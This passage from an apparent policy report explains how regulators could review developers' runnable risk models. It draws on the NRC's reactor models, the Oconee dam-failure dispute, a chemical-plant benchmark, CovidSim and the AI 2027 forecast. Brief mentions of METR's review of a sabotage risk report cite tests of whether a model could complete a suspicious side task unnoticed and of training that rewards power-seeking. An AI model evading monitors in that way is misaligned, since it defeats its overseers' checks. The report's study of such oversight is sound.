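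With a runnable file, the reviewer can change the ranges, add a scenario, or divide the attackers into skilled and unskilled groups and see the total rise. But the file may contain only the final numbers. Suppose it has 23 attempts per attacker instead of 30, which lowers the loss to $9.94 million, just under the limit. If the developer also supplies the evidence and the change history, the reviewer might learn that the experts had answered 30 and that someone at the company entered 23 a week before submitting the file. There may be a good reason for the change, but the reviewer now knows to ask for it.

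Some developers might prefer to keep the file on their own computers and let the regulator send in changes and receive results. This protects trade secrets and is enough for testing inputs that the regulator already knows about. But a reviewer who can't see the formulas would have little chance of noticing that the developer had wrongly treated the steps of an attack as independent.

The most demanding option is for the regulator to keep a separate model, with its own scenarios and inputs. In building it from scratch, the regulator has to decide what belongs in it, and will sometimes include a scenario that the developer left out. A reviewer who starts from the developer's file would find that omission hard to notice. The regulator also has its own risk estimate if the developer's is late or implausible.

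### File formats

A runnable file is useless to a regulator whose software can't open it. American reactor analysts have this problem in a mild form, because they build their models in several programs. The Open-PSA format stores a reactor model's fault trees, event trees and probabilities in a file that different programs can read. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel is a standard for safety cases, and covers claims, the arguments that connect them and the supporting evidence. A developer could use Open-PSA for a calculation and the metamodel for the argument around it. However, SaferAI's risk models are Bayesian networks, which Open-PSA wasn't designed for.

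Neither format can make the sender explain a number. The yearly chance that a particular dam will fail fits in a single field, and the file will run even if nobody has recorded which dams the analyst counted to estimate it. A dispute over such a number at the Oconee power station in South Carolina centered on which dams had been counted.

### What a developer may black out

A developer that hands over more reveals more about its training methods, safeguards and unreleased test results. A risk model can also help attackers more than a prose report does, because it shows how much each step of an attack holds them back. One remedy is to merge the steps in the public version. In the invented example, the developer could publish the 3.6% chance that a whole attempt succeeds and give the four separate chances only to the regulator. The public could still recalculate the loss.

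For written reports, METR has worked out four tests of whether a redaction is acceptable. It applied them to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

- **Scope:** what kind of material has the developer removed, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer, having read the passage, agree with the public reason for removing it?
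- **Balance:** is the redaction a reasonable compromise between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does the missing text bear on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted the four removals, although one of those passages was only commercially sensitive, not intellectual property. It thought the label on the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five in full would have done Anthropic some harm without giving the public much more information about the risk, but that the company could have released part of one with little harm.

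These tests cover only what a developer removes from a report, but some of the most useful information was never in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the system's true score was probably lower than the published one. As a result, METR worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether information from this correspondence should have been in the report.

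A runnable risk model would make it easier to judge whether information withheld from the public is material. A reviewer with the full file could set each withheld input to its lowest and highest plausible values and see whether the result crosses the limit. If it does, that input could change the decision.

### The regulator's own reactor models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own risk models of the plants it regulates. In the early 1980s its analysts used two sets of simplified event trees to study incidents that might have led to accidents. These grew into the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the agency and which cover each plant separately. NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) explains that their fault trees are generally less detailed than those in the plant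 owner's probabilistic risk assessment, though a few parts are more advanced, such as how they model the restoration of electrical power. The SPAR models mostly use industry averages, while owners tend to use their own plant's records.

In 2006 the agency's inspector general recommended a formal process for making sure that its own models matched the plants as built and operated. Staff now work from an official "model of record" for each plant. Analysts can change a copy to study a particular event, but they must submit a request to change the official version. The developers must track any error that could measurably alter the results until they have fixed it or shown that it doesn't matter.

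Keeping so many models up to date is slow. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) lists about thirty that did not yet use the current calculation of common-cause failures for certain events. These events are failures of support systems, such as cooling water, that both shut down a reactor and weaken its defences. The NRC and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute had agreed on a method for modelling these events, but the regulator's estimates were still typically higher than the industry's, mainly because of common-cause failures, which the two sides had not agreed how to estimate. Records couldn't settle the matter, because no plant had ever completely lost its service water, one of the main cooling systems, so the data gave only an upper limit on how often this happens.

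When inspectors find a violation, analysts can use the SPAR model to estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC then grades the violation green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk. For anything worse than green, it asks for the owner's view, which often includes a result from the owner's PRA.

In 2009 outside teams reviewed two of the SPAR models, one for each main type of American reactor. They judged SPAR "an appropriate tool to provide a check on the utility PRA" and a way to prompt questions about it. SPAR is useful in this limited role because a large difference between it and the utility's PRA shows where to investigate, even if both models are wrong.

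### Twelve comparisons

The differences can be very large. Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, compared the owner's result with the regulator's for yellow and red findings since 2000. He directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the NRC as too lenient, and he gave the talk to an audience of campaigners. He presented the results as car speeds, with every owner's speedometer at 55 miles an hour and the NRC's radar gun at anything from 110 to 42,853. Converted back into ratios, they are:

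| Violation | NRC's result divided by the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, heat removal valve ("high") | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, voids in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 1 | 12.5 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 2 | 15.6 |
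| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, heat removal valve ("low") | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

The two sets of models typically give results that differ by a factor of about ten. Lochbaum concluded that until the results were closer, regulators couldn't base decisions on either set, and the models were good only for "amusing storytellin'" and wasting time.

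The NRC's 2013 plan is much more favourable, reporting that about 80% of the SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the owners' and that analysts understood most of the differences. Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. The NRC compared the total risk from failures that start inside a plant in its normal state, while Lochbaum compared the increase in risk caused by a particular fault, and three of his four largest gaps involve floods.

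Suppose two models give the same core damage frequency for a plant, once in 50,000 years, but the first puts the frequency of a severe flood at once in a million years and the second at once in 25,000. While the flood barrier is intact, the flood frequency hardly affects either total. If someone leaves the barrier open for a year, and every such flood then damages the core, the increase in risk is 40 times as large in the second model as in the first. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that two models will give similar estimates of the risk added by a violation.

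Lochbaum's list also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the NRC decides each violation's colour. If an owner calculates a high risk and the NRC a low one, the violation will probably end up green or white and never appear in the comparison. This may partly explain why the NRC's figure is higher in all twelve rows. Two of the rows also describe a single accident's effects on two reactors, and another two concern the same valve.

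Even after allowing for this, a gap of 40 or 779 is too large to ignore, and Lochbaum is right that a grade based on such a number is shaky. His demand for closer agreement is less convincing, because the NRC could easily get agreement by copying the owners' assumptions, and would then have no check on them. It would do better to find out which assumptions cause each gap. The NRC acknowledges in its plan that a few key assumptions sometimes explain a large difference.

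### The dam above Oconee

One such assumption concerned the chance that the Jocassee Dam would fail. The dam is a 385-foot wall of rock and earth about 11 miles north of Oconee, where Duke Energy runs three reactors. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2022), a decision by one of the agency's licensing boards, gives much of the history. When Oconee received its first licence in the early 1970s, regulators did not consider a dam failure credible. In the early 1980s Duke built the standby shutdown facility, a separate building with its own power supply and cooling water, to keep the reactors safe if a fire, flood or intruder disabled the main systems.

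In 1983 Duke estimated that the dam would fail once in 40,000 years and that the flood could rise above the level of the plant's yard. It put a barrier at the building's door. In a 1992 study for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees hydroelectric dams, Duke found that the water would overwhelm the building. NRC inspectors noticed in 1994 that this finding contradicted the risk assessment Duke had given them in 1990. They closed the matter that December, after Duke stopped counting on the building to cope with a rapid dam failure and promised a new analysis.

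The question came up again because Duke had left a hole in the building's flood barrier. It removed a cover in 2003 to make room for a temporary cable and did not identify the breach until 2005. The NRC graded the violation white in 2006, and Duke spent the next eighteen months trying to overturn it. (Lochbaum's Oconee entry must be a different violation, since he included only yellow and red ones.) Both sides agreed that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk and that the important case was a "sunny-day" failure, one not caused by a flood or an earthquake. Duke put the chance at 1.4 in 100,000 a year, or once in about 71,000 years. In November 2007 NRC staff settled on 1.8 in 10,000 a year, about 13 times as high, or once in about 5,500 years.

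*Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard*, an unsigned draft memo by Cunningham, Hiland and Gitter, gives the staff's explanation. Analysts estimate how often dams fail by dividing the number of failures by the number of dam-years, where a dam-year is one dam standing for one year. According to the memo, Duke had left out failures of earth dams but counted the years those dams had stood.

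Figures from the same memo can illustrate how much this matters, although they are not Duke's inputs. Among rockfill dams over 50 feet high, there were 4 failures in 19,900 dam-years. Earth dams of that height had 56 failures in 144,810 dam-years. The rate for rockfill dams alone is:

$\dfrac{4}{19{,}900} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{-4}$

Adding the years of the earth dams without their failures gives:

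$\dfrac{4}{19{,}900 + 144{,}810} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-5}$

The second figure is about an eighth of the first. If the staff described Duke's method correctly, this one mistake could explain most of the disagreement.

### The staff's number had problems too

The regulator confidently rejected Duke's estimate, but its own had weaknesses too. An undated set of NRC staff slides, *Oconee Flood Issue Jocassee Dam Failure Frequency*, derives the frequency of random failure from just two dams, Frenchman in Montana and Skagway in Colorado. The staff did not formally write up their work until March 2010, in *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam* (Vail, Ferrante and Mitman 2010), which notes that parts of the work dated from 2007 and were not formally documented at the time. A regulator would not accept a developer's estimate that was supported and documented this way.

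Vail and colleagues used two databases, an inventory of American dams and a collection of incident reports. They started with 13 failures of large dams made wholly or partly of rock. They then removed failures from before 1900 and those during construction or within a few years of it, since Jocassee had stood for decades. This excluded Frenchman, which failed a year after completion. Six failures remained over 21,490 dam-years, a rate of 2.8 per 10,000 dam-years, or one failure in about 3,600 years for a single dam. This is 20 times Duke's figure.

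They also calculated a range. They began with a broad distribution based on all large dams, equivalent to 0.8333 failures in 2,589 dam-years, and added the new data to it:

$\dfrac{0.8333 + 6}{2{,}589 + 21{,}490} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-4}$

The resulting 90% range runs from 1.3 to 4.8 in 10,000. Duke's estimate is about a ninth of the lower end.

Because the staff wrote down their counting rules, a reader can find weaknesses in the estimate:

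- Their six failures include dams made of both earth and rock, but they counted dam-years only for dams that the inventory lists purely as rockfill. This is the reverse of the mistake they found in Duke's work, and it makes the rate too high.
- One of the six, Dresser No. 4, held back mining waste. Vail and colleagues acknowledged that such dams are in theory built to lower standards, but included it because its construction resembled Jocassee's.
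- Skagway failed during a flood, so it is odd evidence about sunny days. The same is true of Frenchman, the other dam in the slides.

Only two of the failures, Skagway and Taum Sauk in Missouri, were of pure rockfill dams. Taum Sauk's operators pumped too much water into its reservoir. Counting only these two failures lowers the rate to 0.93 in 10,000, or to 1.2 in 10,000 when they are combined with the staff's starting distribution. Both rates are below the staff's range, which accounts for chance in the number of failures but not for the choice of which dams to count.

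This doesn't bring the rate down to Duke's estimate. Vail and colleagues included a table of rates for one to seven failures, and even one failure over the staff's dam-years gives 4.7 in 100,000, more than three times Duke's estimate. A defender of Duke could still argue that Jocassee is better built and more closely watched than an average dam. The staff had already explained that they could not justify an adjustment in either direction because the databases had no consistent information on design or maintenance.

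The slides also raise the familiar question of whether to make a separate estimate for each way the dam could fail and add the results. The staff saw that separate estimates could direct engineers to the weakest part of the dam. But they had too few failures to divide by type, and they worried that different types could share a cause and that the estimated ranges would be too wide to use.

### Ten years to close the case

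Whether the plant was safe enough could depend on which estimate was used. If the flood disabled every means of cooling, as the staff feared, almost any catastrophic failure of the dam would damage the cores. The staff's 2007 estimate would then put the yearly chance of core damage from dam failure at about 1.8 in 10,000, above the NRC's goal of 1 in 10,000 for all causes combined. Duke's estimate would put it far below the goal.

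The draft memo concludes that Oconee lacked adequate protection but could keep running for two years while Duke dealt with the problem. At the staff's rate for dam failure, the chance of the dam failing in that time was about 1 in 2,800. Cunningham and colleagues added that a drought had lowered the lake by 23 feet, that Duke inspected the dam every two weeks, and that an accident would take days to unfold, which left time for an emergency response.

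From 2008 on, the two sides argued mostly about how high the water would rise if the dam failed, rather than how likely it was to fail. In June 2010 the NRC formally recorded Duke's interim protective measures and required the company to identify and make any further changes the plant needed. In January 2011 it accepted Duke's flood analysis as the new basis for protecting the site. Six weeks later an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and the NRC told every American plant to reassess its flood risk. Duke submitted a new analysis with less pessimistic assumptions, and the NRC staff accepted it in April 2016. Duke finished five flood-protection projects that month, and the NRC closed the case in June, ten years after the inspection report and 22 years after inspectors first noticed the contradiction. The wider review after Fukushima lasted until November 2020.

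In the 1990s, the NRC left the new analysis to Duke, and the issue got little attention for a decade. After 2007, the NRC staff had their own estimate, and they kept pressing until Duke built new defences. Other things had also changed, and Fukushima must have added urgency, so this only suggests that the second estimate helped. That estimate didn't reveal the flood problem, which came to light through a conflict between two of Duke's own studies, but it did prevent a low probability from ending the discussion.

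### What the public can see

Outsiders learned most of this late. *Response by Beyond Nuclear and Sierra Club to Joint Motion* (2024) recounts that the NRC kept key information about the flood risk off the public record until Greenpeace, Lochbaum and others requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency released its 2011 safety evaluation in full in 2015 but later withdrew it. When its staff proposed an order in 2024 to restrict the use of sensitive documents in the case, the two environmental groups objected that it would stop them from discussing papers they already lawfully held.

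FERC treats some details of dams and their failure as critical infrastructure information, so the NRC has blacked out the flood heights, and even the units of measurement, in the public copies of several Oconee documents. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the public has the scenario and its probability but is missing much of the information about the damage. Readers of these copies can check the probability by dividing 6 by 21,490, but they can't check whether the wall is higher than the floodwater.

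METR's tests show what is wrong with these redactions. Their scope is narrow, and the justification is plausible, since a saboteur might want to know how much damage a breach would do. The balance is harder to defend, because some of the information was public for years, and the height of the dam, the volume of the lake and the elevation of the plant are still public. The redactions do worst on materiality, because the missing numbers are the ones in dispute.

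The dispute is over Duke's 2021 application to run the reactors for another twenty years. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club argue in their *Petitioners' Reply to Oppositions by Duke Energy Corp. and NRC Staff* that Duke understated the chance of a meltdown and never completed the protection on which the NRC's 2011 evaluation depended. Their expert, Jeffrey Mitman, is one of the three analysts who produced the 2010 dam estimate, and has since left the agency. Duke answers that the staff's 2016 assessment superseded the earlier one and that Mitman's report contains significant errors. Because the flood depths are blacked out, the public can't tell how much protection, if any, was lost between 2011 and 2016.

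The groups have not had a hearing on these claims. In February 2022 the licensing board turned them down because NRC rules treat the environmental effects of such accidents as largely settled for all plants, and the groups had not shown the special circumstances needed for an exception. A board rejected their second attempt, in a separate proceeding, in January 2025. The NRC renewed the licences that March while an appeal was pending, as its rules allow, and they now run until 2053 and 2054. On 15 June 2026 the commissioners upheld the denial (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026) and ruled that nobody can use an NRC hearing to challenge FERC's decisions about what to redact. In July a federal appeals court rejected the same groups' separate challenge to the NRC's general process for renewing licences (ExchangeMonitor, *D.C. Circuit rejects Beyond Nuclear challenge to NRC renewal process*,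 2026). Beyond Nuclear has promised to keep contesting long extensions.

### A second model for AI

An AI regulator would do better to keep one model for each kind of threat, such as ransomware or a particular class of biological weapon, and enter new test results whenever a developer finishes a system. SaferAI's networks already work this way. The NRC can keep a separate model for each plant because reactors change slowly, but an AI system may be obsolete within a year. The cost would be small for a government, since SaferAI's one full panel of experts cost $10,000.

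Independence would be harder to get than money. NRC staff could challenge Duke because they had dam records that didn't come from Duke. If an AI regulator takes its test scores from the developer and uses the same crime survey for its baseline and the same language model for its expert judgements, its results and the developer's may agree closely and both be wrong. A regulator would at least want to have its own panel of experts and run some tests itself. METR already does part of this on a small scale. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, it used its own measurements of how long a software task the system could complete, and results from tests it had not yet released.

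The regulator would also have to decide whether to show its model to developers. It might want to keep the model secret so that companies can't tailor their answers to it, as American bank regulators long did with parts of their stress-test models. The NRC, by contrast, sends its more important incident analyses to plant owners and asks whether they reflect the plant's real design and operation. Sharing the model is probably the better starting point for AI, because developers know things about their systems and safeguards that no outsider does, and a regulator's first model will contain many mistakes that they could correct.

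## Reviewing the model by changing it

A regulator that has received a runnable file still has to decide what to change in it. Changing numbers at random reveals little about a calculation with dozens of inputs, and reading it through seldom reveals what is missing. A workable review has six steps:

1. Before opening the file, write down the ways the AI system could cause harm.
2. Run the file unchanged and check that it gives the developer's result.
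3. Trace each input to its evidence, and compare the developer's scenarios with your own list.
4. Vary the inputs over the range that the evidence can support, one at a time and then together.
5. Replace parts of the structure, such as a formula or the way it groups attackers.
6. Record each disagreement with its effect on the result.

Writing the list first keeps the developer's choices from shaping it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a similar comparison for safety cases.

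*Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models* (Henderson, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) found that the second step usually fails. Of 100 randomly chosen papers, 19 linked to any code, and only 4 gave all their published results when the calculations were rerun. Of the 100 most cited papers, 48 linked to code and 11 reproduced fully. These rates were low even though the researchers set no time limit and fixed small faults, such as misnamed folders, themselves. Even in journals that required a statement about code, only 18 of 34 papers had a working link. A rule that developers must hand over a file should therefore also require that the file runs, which the regulator can check on the day it arrives.

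### Which dispute deserves the time

In the invented example from earlier sections, an AI system raises the expected yearly loss from one kind of cyber attack to $12.96 million, and the limit is $10 million. Suppose the reviewers trace two of the inputs and find the evidence weaker than the developer implied. The developer used 30 attempts per attacker per year, but the evidence supports anything from 20 to 60. The developer also used a success rate of 0.3 for the third step of the attack, and the evidence supports 0.25 to 0.35.

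Varying the attempts moves the loss to anywhere between $8.64 million and $25.92 million. Varying the third step moves it only to between $10.8 million and $15.12 million. Analysts call this exercise sensitivity analysis. Because the loss is proportional to the number of attempts, the reviewers can also work out where the decision changes:

$30 \times \dfrac{10}{12.96} \approx 23.1$

If attackers make 23 attempts or fewer a year, the AI system is within the limit. The third step can't change the decision by itself, because its success rate would have to fall below about 0.23, which is outside the range. So the reviewers should focus on the number of attempts, and they don't need an exact figure. If they can show that attackers make at least 28 attempts a year, the loss is over the limit even with the lowest value for the third step, and they don't need to settle the dispute over that value.

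They have to vary the two inputs together to find this out. Changing only the number of attempts to 25, or only the third-step success rate to 0.25, gives a loss of $10.8 million, which is still above the limit. Making both changes reduces the loss to $9 million.

The formula multiplies all the inputs together, so a 1% change in any of them changes the loss by 1%. The number of attempts matters more only because people know less about it. A developer can therefore make an important input look harmless by giving it a narrow range, so reviewers should set the ranges themselves.

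### Doubts about inputs, structure and completeness

A reviewer who varies only a model's inputs accepts its formula and its list of scenarios. For reactors, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates three kinds of uncertainty and recommends a different treatment for each. The NRC published it for its own staff and for plant owners.

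Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input to a formula that everyone accepts. Analysts give the input a probability distribution and carry that distribution through the calculation.

Doubt about a model's structure ("model uncertainty") arises when experts could represent the same thing in several ways and none is clearly right. Reactor analysts disagree, for example, about how the seals on a coolant pump fail when they lose cooling. Analysts usually choose one version and check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. Some alternatives change only the probability of one event, and analysts can explore those with standard measures of importance. Others change the logic, such as whether a plant needs one working pump or two, so the analyst has to rebuild that part of the calculation.

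Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysts left out. They may know about an omission, such as earthquakes or the effects of poor management, but have lacked the time or a method to include it. They can then extend the calculation, or make a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that the missing part is too small to matter. Drouin and colleagues offer no calculation for omissions that nobody has thought of. For these, the NRC relies on safety margins, several layers of defence, and monitoring after the decision.

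Analysts of reactor risk can stop arguing about alternatives once there is a "consensus model", a published and peer-reviewed approach that the relevant experts have widely adopted. It's hard to think of an equivalent for how criminals will use an AI system, so disputes about the model's structure will probably take up more of a review than they do for reactors.

A structural change to the invented example can have a larger effect than either input. Suppose the experts gave the success rates for the four steps (0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4) with a typical attacker in mind. The reviewers think half of the attempts come from skilled attackers, with rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.6, and half from unskilled ones, with rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.2. The averages at each step are the same as before. But the chance that an attempt succeeds is now:

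$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1512) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0036) = 0.0774$

This is more than twice the developer's 0.036, and the loss rises to about $27.9 million.

For completeness, suppose the reviewers' own list includes an attack that the developer left out, in which criminals break into a software supplier and reach 500 small companies at once. If this has a 1% chance of happening in a year and costs each company $200,000, it adds $1 million to the expected loss. The reviewers' record might then look like this:

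| Change | Kind of doubt | Expected yearly loss | Could it bring the loss under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 attempts instead of 30 | Input | $8.64–25.92 million | Yes |
| Third step 0.25 to 0.35 instead of 0.3 | Input | $10.8–15.12 million | Not alone |
| 25 attempts and third step 0.25 | Two inputs | $9 million | Yes |
| Separate skilled and unskilled attackers | Structure | $27.9 million | No |
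| Add the attack through a supplier | Completeness | $13.96 million | No |

The supplier attack, which looks minor here, would matter in two situations. If the developer had used 23 attempts, the loss would have been $9.94 million, and the attack's extra $1 million would have taken it over the limit. If the regulator cared more about disasters than average losses, a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million at once might be the most important line in the file. A record of this kind also lets the regulator see whether the developer's choices all push the estimate in the same direction, which may be a sign of deliberate bias.

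### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A European project called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, offers evidence on how far apart competent reviewers would be if they each built the calculation from scratch. Seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. They had the same documents, visited the plant once together, and shared the answers to their questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how six of the teams calculated probabilities, while the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident.

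The teams' lists of scenarios differed a lot in detail, but every team identified the most important accidents. That gives some reason to hope that such lists don't miss major accidents, though the dangers of an ammonia tank are much more familiar than those of a new AI system.

The teams' probability estimates, however, differed widely, and for some accidents the highest was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The organisers found that many of these differences arose because the teams had interpreted the question differently. For the rupture of one pipe, the teams had assumed lengths between 10 and 900 metres, which can change the estimate by a factor of 90. One team counted the pipe as in use for 20 hours a year, while others counted it as in use all year round, which can change the estimate by a factor of 438. Teams had also used different databases of past failures, or taken different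 numbers from the same database, and disagreed about which causes of failure to include.

The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the eleven accidents.

| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
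| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Unloading arm comes off a ship | 1,400 | 620 |
| Unloading arm comes off a truck | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Agreeing on the facts removed most of the disagreement about pipes but hardly any about the truck's unloading arm, where one team's estimate was far above the others. That team had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It found failure data only for the first cause and guessed the other three, which made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. But trucks do drive off while still connected, so the other teams' estimates may have been too low. A regulator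 who had the files, and not just the totals, could see that the outlier came from three guesses and ask for evidence about them.

The report's figures show that the truck's tank was also an exception to the general improvement, although the report names the truck's arm as the only one. The spread of estimates for the tank grew about twentyfold between rounds because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

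That revision also weakens one of the project's more reassuring findings. In the first round, the six teams that calculated probabilities agreed that the truck's tank was the least likely accident and mostly agreed on the most likely ones, so Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the ranking was more reliable than the probabilities themselves. After the revision, one team ranked the truck's tank fourth most likely of the eleven accidents. The ranking is probably still safer to rely on than the absolute figures, but the same errors can affect it.

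The team that counted barriers had reached nearly the opposite ranking. It rated an accident involving the truck's tank among the most likely because it had found only one or two barriers to prevent it, and its method ignored how strong those barriers were. The same problem would arise if a developer argued that an AI system was safe because an attacker had to defeat three safeguards.

Estimates of the harm also varied widely. One team estimated that gas from a catastrophic failure of one of the pressurised tanks could kill people up to 570 metres away, while another estimated 3,800 metres. The larger circle covers 44 times the area, which matters when deciding where to build houses. The estimates differed partly because the teams had no agreed definition of "catastrophic rupture". For the large refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped at once, some that the inner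 steel tank failed but the concrete wall around it held, and one that 40% of the roof broke. For a leak from a ship, the estimates differed because of a gap in scientific knowledge about how much ammonia would evaporate from the water. The teams' figures ranged from 8% to 60%.

A later Dutch exercise had better results. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compares five sets of software tools on an imaginary plant and finds that their estimates differ by about a factor of ten, and by more where the official handbooks described the method poorly. Common instructions evidently help, though they may also lead everyone to make the same mistake.

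Lauridsen and colleagues use "operational" uncertainty to mean differences that come from analysts' choices rather than from gaps in science. They cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between teams. This is good evidence that a reviewer who varies inputs only within the developer's own ranges will underestimate the uncertainty. It also supports asking for a second model, as the NRC does, though even the NRC would learn little from the comparison without first fixing the definitions.

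### CovidSim

Reviewers can also reproduce a result almost exactly and still learn little about whether it is right. In March 2020, a group led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London used a simulation called CovidSim to estimate that COVID-19 could kill up to half a million people in the United Kingdom if the government took no measures. People have cited this forecast as a main reason for the lockdown that followed, but the group did not publish its code immediately. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

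After the group released a reworked version, Stephen Eglen of Cambridge ran it. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific papers, and its certificate (CODECHECK, 2020) is dated 29 May, ten weeks after the report. Most of his numbers were within 5% of the published ones, according to the University of Cambridge, and he confirmed the report's main findings about the effect of lockdown measures. He did not review the epidemiology, so his check counters the charge that the published numbers came from a broken program without showing whether the assumptions were right.

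Another group of researchers then varied CovidSim's inputs. The model has 940, too many to vary together, and many are irrelevant to COVID-19. The researchers narrowed the list to 60 and then to 19, partly on advice from the Imperial team. They ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, which differed in how fast the virus spread and in when the government would tighten and relax its measures.

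Three inputs together accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how well social distancing reduces contact, and how long case isolation takes to begin. Individual inputs, each varied alone, explained roughly 80% to 90% of the total variation, and interactions between them explained the rest. Relative to the averages, the uncertainty in the result was two to three times as large as the uncertainty in the inputs. In the scenario with stricter measures, the average forecast was almost double the forecast from the default inputs, and the worst runs gave five or six times as many deaths as the original report.

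Yet neither range captured the actual number of deaths well. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both scenarios, probably because the real one had begun earlier than the Imperial team assumed. The researchers had varied 19 inputs but held the scenario fixed, and much of the error came from the scenario. The Imperial team, however, had not promised to predict deaths over the following months. Its main message, that the government would need several measures at once, didn't depend on the exact figures.

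CovidSim also shows how a reviewer can become dependent on the developer. An outsider facing 940 inputs will probably ask the developer which ones matter, and will then tend to test what the developer already worries about. A regulator could at least pick some of the remaining inputs at random and vary those too.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The clearest case of outsiders changing an AI forecast by working through its code involves *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. One of its supporting documents estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a forecast of a date rather than a risk model, but the forecasters published their code and offered money for criticism, so outsiders could examine and change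 it as a regulator would a risk model.

The most detailed review came from a pseudonymous blogger who works as a computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simpler of the two methods in the forecast extends METR's measurements of how long a software task AI systems can complete, judged by how long it takes a person. It starts at 15 minutes. In a little under half of the simulations, the length doubles after 4.5 months and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The time for all the doublings together is then:

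$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \cdots = \dfrac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$

The model fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite by then regardless of its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. Trying an absurd input is a quick way to find a structural fault, and it requires no knowledge of the subject.

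titotal also found that the forecasters had given no range to the starting length or to the 10%, although the 10% was among the most influential numbers in the calculation. In places the written description didn't match what the code did. These problems were easy to miss even for someone who edited the file. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader recalls having set the probability of the accelerating curve to almost zero because it looked suspicious. That removed the curve's effect without revealing how strange it was.

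In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters reject most of the criticisms but accept several errors. They corrected all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones they found themselves. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the corrections moved this method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing a single bug in the code's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research accounted for nine of the 27 months.

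That is a large correction for a calculation of about 300 lines. The project had said that hundreds of people reviewed its text, some of them only in part, but evidently none of them caught the bug. It was found by running the code, which is a different task from reading the scenario.

The forecasters still defend the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more weight than their original 45%. They argue that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, which it can reach in finite time only if growth is faster than exponential. This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up eventually, but it doesn't support a steady 10% reduction starting in 2025, which is the particular curve titotal had asked for evidence of. The review settled what the code did, but the parties still disagree about what it should do. *Analyzing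 a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes many of the disagreements to how closely a forecast should have to match past data, and calls titotal too strict about this in several places.

### Language models as reviewers

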